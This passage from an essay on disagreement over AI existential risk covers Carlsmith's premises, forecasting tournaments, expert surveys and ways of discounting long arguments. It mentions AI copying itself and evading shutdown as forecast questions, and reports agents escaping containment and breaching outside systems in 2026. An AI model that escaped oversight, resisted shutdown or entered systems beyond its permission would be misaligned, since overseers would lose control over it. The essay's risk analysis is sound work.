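| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Some seek power and do enormous damage | 25% | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 5% | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six figures | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Stated figure for all six together | 1% | 5% |

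The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their figures multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest difference is at premise 5, where their figure is an eighth of his. They thought safe systems might well be hard to build, and that unsafe ones might do a trillion dollars of damage, but they found it very unlikely that people would then lose control permanently. They also gave premise 6 only 40%, so they thought that even if AI did disempower nearly everyone for good, the result would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe.

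The group's stated figure for all six premises, 1%, is about five times the product of its separate answers. This doesn't prove that any superforecaster made a mistake, because each figure summarises many people's answers to one question, and such summaries can break the chain rule even when every individual follows it. Suppose three forecasters judge only premises 5 and 6. The first gives them 5% and 90%, the second 1% and 40%, and the third 20% and 30%. The median answers are 5% and 40%, which multiply to 2%, but the forecasters' own products are 4.5%, 0.4% and 6%, with a median of 4.5%. Averages can mislead too, as the example of Anna and Ben showed.

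Some of the superforecasters may also have overestimated the probability of the conjunction, as most of the physicians did in the study by Arkes and colleagues. Good Judgment published the individual forecasts, so multiplying each person's answers separately would show how much of the gap comes from such errors.

The superforecasters gave a higher figure, 6%, when asked how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This is consistent with the 1%, because the question assumes AGI arrives and allows an extra 130 years. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the chance of both AGI by then and a catastrophe by 2200 is about 2.4% (40% × 6%), although this calculation also multiplies group figures. The 2.4% is higher than 1% partly because the period is longer and partly because the catastrophe didn't have to follow Carlsmith's six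 premises.

Carlsmith said he updated only "somewhat" because few of the written arguments he had read so far moved him, and because he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters' numbers on questions decades away. Another reason was that he had already accounted for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether skeptics and worried experts could persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

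The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on distant questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

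The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. The worried participants also misjudged other people's opinions, which is better evidence that they had been talking mainly to one another, but they could still be right about AI. The superforecasters didn't change their views either, so any bias towards confirming evidence may have affected them too.

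A simpler explanation, which Scott Alexander suggested, is that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that team discussion dwindled as the tournament went on.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to represent each other fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. It had 22 participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk, and included AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the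 subject well.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum and held about 35 moderated, hour-long video calls. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. By the end, each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

The participants' forecasts barely changed. The median skeptic's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4, so events outside the project had changed their minds. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected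 a typing error.

This makes it hard to argue that skeptics of this kind haven't heard the case. But the study can't show how a typical skeptic would react, because the organisers chose skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. Months of argument had already failed to persuade them.

When asked for their best arguments, the skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Three said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about the long chain of required steps. One concerned participant said that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, as Carlsmith does, while concerned people start from the steps needed for survival, as Soares does.

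The two groups agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median in the concerned group was 88%. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that such AI would not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone. Their median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% in the concerned group.

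Part of the gap comes from a strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled over eight billion people wouldn't count, although it could satisfy Carlsmith's premises. But the disagreement remained when the question was broader. The median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

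Timing explains more of the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics put the chance of a group of bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 30%, and concerned participants put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over centuries. One skeptic said their view of the risk would change substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later. A skeptic like this accepts much of the argument but thinks its steps will take longer.

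### Questions that could change their minds

The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the long-term danger. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. To compare the best of them, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far a person's forecast would move. If it goes from q to p, the size of the change is

p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

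A question's value is the average of this quantity over its two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. For example, someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. A yes would raise their estimate of the risk to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. That question is worth about 2% as much to them as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

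By this measure, 2% was a fairly good score. Even when participants could each pick the question most useful to them, the median value was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. The table gives the median answers for some of the questions. The median skeptic started with a 0.1% estimate of catastrophe, and the median concerned participant started with 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance of a yes | Skeptics' risk estimate after a yes | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's risk estimate after a yes |
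|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one within three years | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.2% | 33% | 26% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
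| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |

The question about evaluators did the most to bring the groups together, but on average the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 23-point gap between a typical pair. Most of that narrowing would come from a no, which would make concerned participants slightly less worried because years had passed without the danger appearing. A yes would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten, but the skeptics thought a yes was very unlikely.

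Probability theory also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their estimates. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that new evidence would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.2%. So a skeptic who expects to remain one isn't necessarily being stubborn, because anyone confident in a low estimate has to expect that most future evidence will leave it low.

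Each side would pay more attention to its own experts. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. One skeptic explained that these researchers think very differently and aren't persuasive now, so a change in their views might not matter. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would have a good reason for changing their minds, rather than meaning that they would simply copy them.

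Most of the questions run until 2030, but at least one already has a likely answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The crux is about a contest in 2030, so it remains open, but a yes looks far more likely than either group thought.

The skeptics estimated that a yes would raise their median only to 0.2%, and that an AI solution to one of the famous mathematical problems would raise it only to 0.12%. Showing such a skeptic another impressive AI achievement mostly adds evidence for a step the skeptic already accepts.

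But people may be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants had said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI. Their answers about the two escalating disasters also depended heavily on how long they thought. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting.

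### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
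| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had predicted the Olympiad gold for 2035, and the experts for 2030. The pattern continued afterwards. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were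 also too slow.

The superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to distrust their predictions of when AI will reach a given ability. It matters less for their conclusion about Carlsmith's argument, because the group that reviewed his premises had already given the first one a probability of 80%. Raising that to 100% would increase the product of the premises' probabilities only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Faster progress should matter more to skeptics like those in the collaboration, who expected AI to become dangerous but thought it would take centuries.

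Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Most of the resolved questions were not about AI, and none tested whether people could regain control of a powerful AI system. A good short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100.

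### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

People surveying AI researchers have asked how likely a catastrophe is more often than why people doubt it. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes from AI. To learn the reasons, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. Gates noted that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to more philosophical writing.

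Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned the most common ones into survey statements. About a tenth of those emailed the survey responded, and 111 experts took part. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

Some of these experts rejected steps that the superforecasters had accepted. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, here meaning AI better than the best human scientists at research, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. On control, 37% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always turn off a system that behaved badly.

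Some of the experts thought that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated but still deserved attention. While 43% said the risks were overstated, 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well participants knew various safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying in operation. Participants who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Another concept was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew about it, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

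Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, teaching people the concepts should make them more worried. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, while those who find the first few arguments weak will probably stop reading. People may also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and a small group that knew all the terms and was very concerned could produce much of the correlation. At −0.23, the correlation also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

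The skeptics in the collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk near 0.1%, which is evidence that ignorance doesn't explain skepticism in general. But most of them were superforecasters, and a machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might react differently to studying the subject.

Field's survey included a small test of this. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated their agreement with the statements before and after reading it. One text was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another was a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of rapid AI progress. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that didn't mention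 AGI or extinction.

Readers became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One objected that people who argue like Aschenbrenner extend a line on a graph without asking whether the trend will last. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, alarming headlines did raise concern, but most participants were not experts.

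### Forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts help separate doubts about what AI will be able to do from doubts about what those abilities would lead to. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

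| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 varies by a factor of five with the speed of progress, so an expert who comes to expect faster progress should become more worried. But even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century. Most of the experts' doubt therefore remains even if they accept that AI will soon equal or surpass people.

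Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction can't come from a general belief that AI is harmless, because the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

Surveys can seem to disagree more than they do because they define catastrophe differently. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a massive scale. That is far higher than 1% by 2030, even in a world of rapid progress. But the study counted either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a disaster that killed nobody could qualify.

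The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, is involved in a newer project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Its forecasters are AI models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (11 September 2026). Harford reports that their forecasts for the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Their forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 8.5% by 2050. The institute's human experts put the risk from AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

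The models' general agreement with the experts is weaker support than it looks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web before giving a probability, so it can find and follow the human forecasts. The models are nearly as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, but no human or machine has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. The Outlook is probably more useful for tracking change, since it updates every week. It also forecasts smaller harms, and people will be able to check those forecasts much sooner.

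### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AI agents entered outside systems in other incidents that year. Many skeptics in the collaboration had said they would give more weight to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. One of their questions listed hacking by an AI system acting on its own as an example of power-seeking, but the answer would count as yes only if the developers also tried to disable or destroy the system. The median skeptic had given a yes a 5% chance and said it would raise the risk of catastrophe to 0.2%.

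The incidents are most relevant to premises 1 and 3 of Carlsmith's argument. Breaking into another organisation's computers takes planning and skill, and Carlsmith lists hacking among the abilities that could make a system powerful. But the agents weren't necessarily better than the best human hackers, which premise 1 would require them to be if hacking were their only advanced ability.

An agent's escape from a test environment shows that its developers failed to control it, but they may have made a mistake that is easy to correct. The escape alone therefore does not establish premise 3, that safe systems are hard to build. If the agent broke into a system to complete an assigned task, that suggests it gave too little weight to limits. It would be much stronger evidence for premise 3 if the agent gathered money or computing power to use later against its developers.

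The incidents also give some support to premise 4, because they show deployed or nearly deployed agents acting outside the limits people set. But that premise requires about a trillion dollars of damage, and small incidents might make damage on that scale less likely if they lead companies and governments to improve their defences. The incidents give little evidence about whether people could lose control permanently, and none about whether such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

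Superforecasters who became certain of premises 1 and 3 but kept their 2023 estimates for the other premises would still estimate a total probability of only about 0.45%. To raise that much further, they would need evidence about the later premises, such as companies repeatedly failing to shut down a rogue system, or each new breach taking longer to contain than the last.

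## Reasons to distrust a long argument when no single step looks false

The superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's fifth premise a 5% chance objected to a particular step. Other skeptics can't find a premise among the six that they would call false, but still don't believe the conclusion. They distrust this kind of reasoning, or the conditions that produced it. People often have good reason to resist an argument they can't refute, though proponents sometimes mistake this resistance for a refusal to think. It is harder to say how much these reasons should lower a person's credence, and whether they can justify dismissing the danger altogether.

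### When a false argument would sound just as good

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory by writers such as Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose cases each seemed unbeatable but contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

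Epistemic learned helplessness is his name for this policy. A person who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field stops letting arguments in that field change their mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, supports the policy:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false).

If a claim would have an equally convincing argument even if it were false, hearing that argument shouldn't change the odds that it is true. If true claims are only somewhat more likely to have convincing arguments, the odds should rise only a little. Suppose a reader would find the best argument convincing for 90% of the true claims in a field and 60% of the false ones. Hearing a convincing argument for one of these claims should then raise the reader's credence in it from 5% to only about 7%.

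A law student commenting on the essay gave the example of compulsory sterilisation in the United States, saying that nearly everyone behind it, including the Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments. When the Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler had been wrong about everything else and wondered whether he had just been lucky. Someone who can't say where an argument fails may still be right to reject it, but someone who resists every new argument will also reject good ones.

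Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

The policy also requires someone to defer to. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median answer to most versions was 5%, so a reader who deferred to these researchers instead of judging the arguments would be about as worried as one who accepted Carlsmith's original argument.

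### Checking the speaker as well as the claim

Alexander adopted his policy deliberately, but Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that everybody guards against misinformation in less deliberate ways. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe.

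These checks can conflict. Suppose a reader respects an AI researcher who says that software could wipe out humanity, but the reader is sure that it never could. The reader has to either think less of the researcher or become less sure about software. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores consistency, which may well mean trusting the researcher less.

A speaker can overcome this resistance with an argument showing that the conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts. Sperber and colleagues think reasoning mainly serves to persuade wary listeners and to help listeners judge such attempts. That would explain why people are so much better at finding support for their own side than for the other. Among people who disagree but want the right answer, this bias can save effort, because each side looks for its own arguments and checks the other's.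 Among people who already agree, it tends to push everyone towards a more extreme view. A skeptic therefore has some reason to be suspicious of an argument developed within a like-minded group, such as people who fear AI or people who sell it.

Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on guard. If so, skeptics who demand better reasons may improve the arguments they reject.

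Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how a listener should combine the two checks. If a source may be unreliable, the probability of hearing its report when a claim H is true is

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

Doubt about a source's reliability limits how far its claims should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader gives a source a 60% chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable source would make the claim half the time whether or not it was true. Even if a reliable source is never wrong, the reader should expect to hear the claim only four times as often when it is true (80%) as when it is false (20%). A reader who first gave the claim a 5% chance of being true should raise that to about 17%, and better evidence from the same source can't raise it further.

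Hahn and colleagues studied 97 sixth-form students in South Wales to test whether people reason this way. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, there was one experiment or fifty, and Dave read about it in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Their ratings were higher for *Science* than for the email and higher for fifty experiments than for one, and the number of experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*.

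The limit applies only to what a reader takes on trust. Jimmy can't check whether the fifty experiments took place, but a reader of Carlsmith's report can check much of the reasoning. It is harder to check what the report has left out.

### Arguments that nobody has developed

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote about why high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. He quoted a discussion in his group that compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders usually seem to be winning. Similarly, an engineer who puts the risk from AI at one in a million will probably not spend years writing rebuttals.

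A reader who weighs every available argument fairly can still be misled if one side has developed more of its arguments than the other. Suppose there are five good arguments on each side, and each one doubles the odds of catastrophe or halves them, depending on its side. Someone who starts at 5% and hears all ten should finish at 5%. If critics have developed only two of their five, the same reader will finish at about 30%.

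Sempere was also concerned about social pressure. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and argued that separating people from their usual surroundings makes them easier to persuade of false beliefs as well as true ones.

As the forecasters acknowledged, correct views can also have an unfair advantage in argument. Defenders of evolution had similar collections of replies to creationists, and evolution is true. One commenter on Sempere's post thought that social pressure outside these communities mostly favoured dismissing the risk. The commenter granted that critics' efforts had been shallower, but argued that an imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because fewer important points remain undiscovered. That is reassuring only if some of the people searching were trying to find objections. Thorstad's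 work on power-seeking is the kind of sustained criticism that Sempere found lacking, and every such contribution weakens the case for a large discount.

Sempere discounted the arguments moderately. He put the chance of doom at about 10% and mostly criticized estimates of 70% or 80%. Another commenter, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found the arguments fairly persuasive but discounted them for reasons like Sempere's and ended up near 5%. A third suspected that people often say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule the risk out.

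### Words that change meaning along the way

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. His example is Georgism, the proposal to raise all government revenue from a tax on land value. The argument looks sound. Nobody can make more land, so taxing it should not distort anyone's decisions. But somebody has to measure the land's value separately from the value of what people have built there, and that step may introduce inefficiency.

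In arguments about AI, words such as "powerful" and "intelligent" carry the same risk. Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily powerful system would be very dangerous and that AI will keep improving. But he doubts that this tells us much about particular dangers in the near future, when systems will be powerful in a weaker sense. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspects that people who think about AI risk have a related habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a slight economic incentive to build dangerous systems seems irresistible. She admits that this diagnosis may be unfair.

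If a term changes meaning between steps, the final probability can change a lot. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI will outperform experts at some important task by 2040, but only a 20% chance that it will be able to defeat every human defence. If a system that could defeat every defence would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from such systems is 10%. Someone who calls both kinds of system "powerful AI" and multiplies the 95% by the 50% will get 47.5%.

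Readers can test whether a word's meaning has shifted by replacing the word with its full definition at every step. Carlsmith defined APS systems partly so that all the premises would be about the same thing, and a skeptic who suspects a shift should be able to say where it happens. Skeptics can make the same mistake. A commenter on Sempere's post complained that people conclude from "today's AI isn't scary" that nobody will ever build scary AI, when the weakness of current systems is only a reason to expect the danger later.

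### The record of failed predictions

People have often predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong. Some skeptics put predictions of AI catastrophe in the same class and give them a very low probability before looking at the details. This argument is most persuasive as a point about human judgment. If intelligent, sincere people have repeatedly convinced themselves that disaster was coming, then the conviction of such people today is weak evidence that they are right.

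The estimated risk depends on which reference class a person chooses. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither class closely matches AI, and choosing between them takes an argument. The record of failed predictions is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

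Repeated warnings about one danger are a special case. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, and the patient takes it without harm. If the patient keeps raising the dose, a careful doctor will keep warning and be wrong every time until the dose is harmful.

Suppose the drug becomes harmful at one of ten increases, each equally likely. The first increase has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the fifth, after four safe ones, has about a 17% chance. The doctor's fifth warning therefore deserves more attention than the first, even though the earlier four were wrong. But suppose there was also initially a 50% chance that the drug was harmless at any dose. Four safe increases then raise that chance to 62.5%, and the risk from the next increase rises only from 5%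 to about 6%. So the patient and the doctor can both cite the four safe increases in their favour.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a response to another of Alexander's essays, discusses a security guard who hears noises at a shop that burglars almost never visit and learns to assume they are the wind. With one noise a night and one burglary in 15 years, this rule is right about 5,474 times out of 5,475, but the shop might as well not employ a guard. Dismissing every prediction of doom would also be right nearly every time, but it can't help anyone decide whether a particular warning is the exception.

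### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Many people suspect a trick when somebody multiplies a small probability by a vast loss. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can promise a reward so large that your expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. Any reasoning that leads you to hand it over has probably gone wrong somewhere.

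The arithmetic of AI risk can look similar. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, which he thinks is surely worth doing.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Price suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious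 accidents on commercial flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

Price grants that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who puts the risk at 5%, or even 0.1%. It won't persuade a reader who thinks the chance is one in a billion, unless they have reason to trust the people who give higher figures. Price admits that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm.

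Huge stakes also don't make the catastrophe more probable. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. The doctors don't have to believe every patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. A skeptic can therefore support precautions against AI without thinking catastrophe any more likely.

### How much to allow for a flawed argument

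These grounds for distrust all raise the chance that an argument has a fault its readers haven't found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report can supply only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The reader has to decide how far to trust the argument, and what probability to assign to catastrophe if the argument fails (the fallback).

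Ord and colleagues begin with a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, then the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The table applies the formula to this example and to three invented arguments.

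| Argument | Its probability of catastrophe | Trust in the argument | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reassuring report | 0.0000001% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Reassuring argument | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Worrying argument | 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| Very alarming argument | 90% | 80% | 10% | 74% |

A 50% chance that the worrying argument is flawed lowers its estimate from 5% to 3% (5% × 50% + 1% × 50%). A chance of only 10% that the reassuring argument is flawed raises its estimate from 0.1% to 0.59% (0.1% × 90% + 5% × 10%), about six times as high. A person who discounts only arguments for catastrophe misses cases like the second, where doubt raises the estimated risk.

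General distrust also has to be nearly total before it can turn 5% into a very low number. To reach 0.1%, a skeptic with a fallback of 0.05% can give the 5% argument only about a 1% chance of being sound. Few of the reasons above justify that much distrust by themselves. A skeptic with an estimate that low probably also objects to one of the steps or has strong independent reasons for a low estimate.

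The trust figure should cover only faults that the argument's own probabilities leave out, such as a missing route to safety, a badly chosen concept or a mistake in combining the numbers. Carlsmith's 5% already reflects doubts about his premises, so those doubts shouldn't lower the trust figure too. The fallback should also include the chance of catastrophe by other routes, so it is rarely zero.

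Ord and colleagues sort faults into faults of theory, model and calculation. The physicist Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know about radioactive decay. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out an important reaction. As an example of calculation errors, they cite hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

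A longer argument has more steps that could contain an unnoticed error. Before the RHIC, an American particle collider, began work, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. Their calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was about a 0.3% chance that at least one did, which is far larger than the risk they had calculated.

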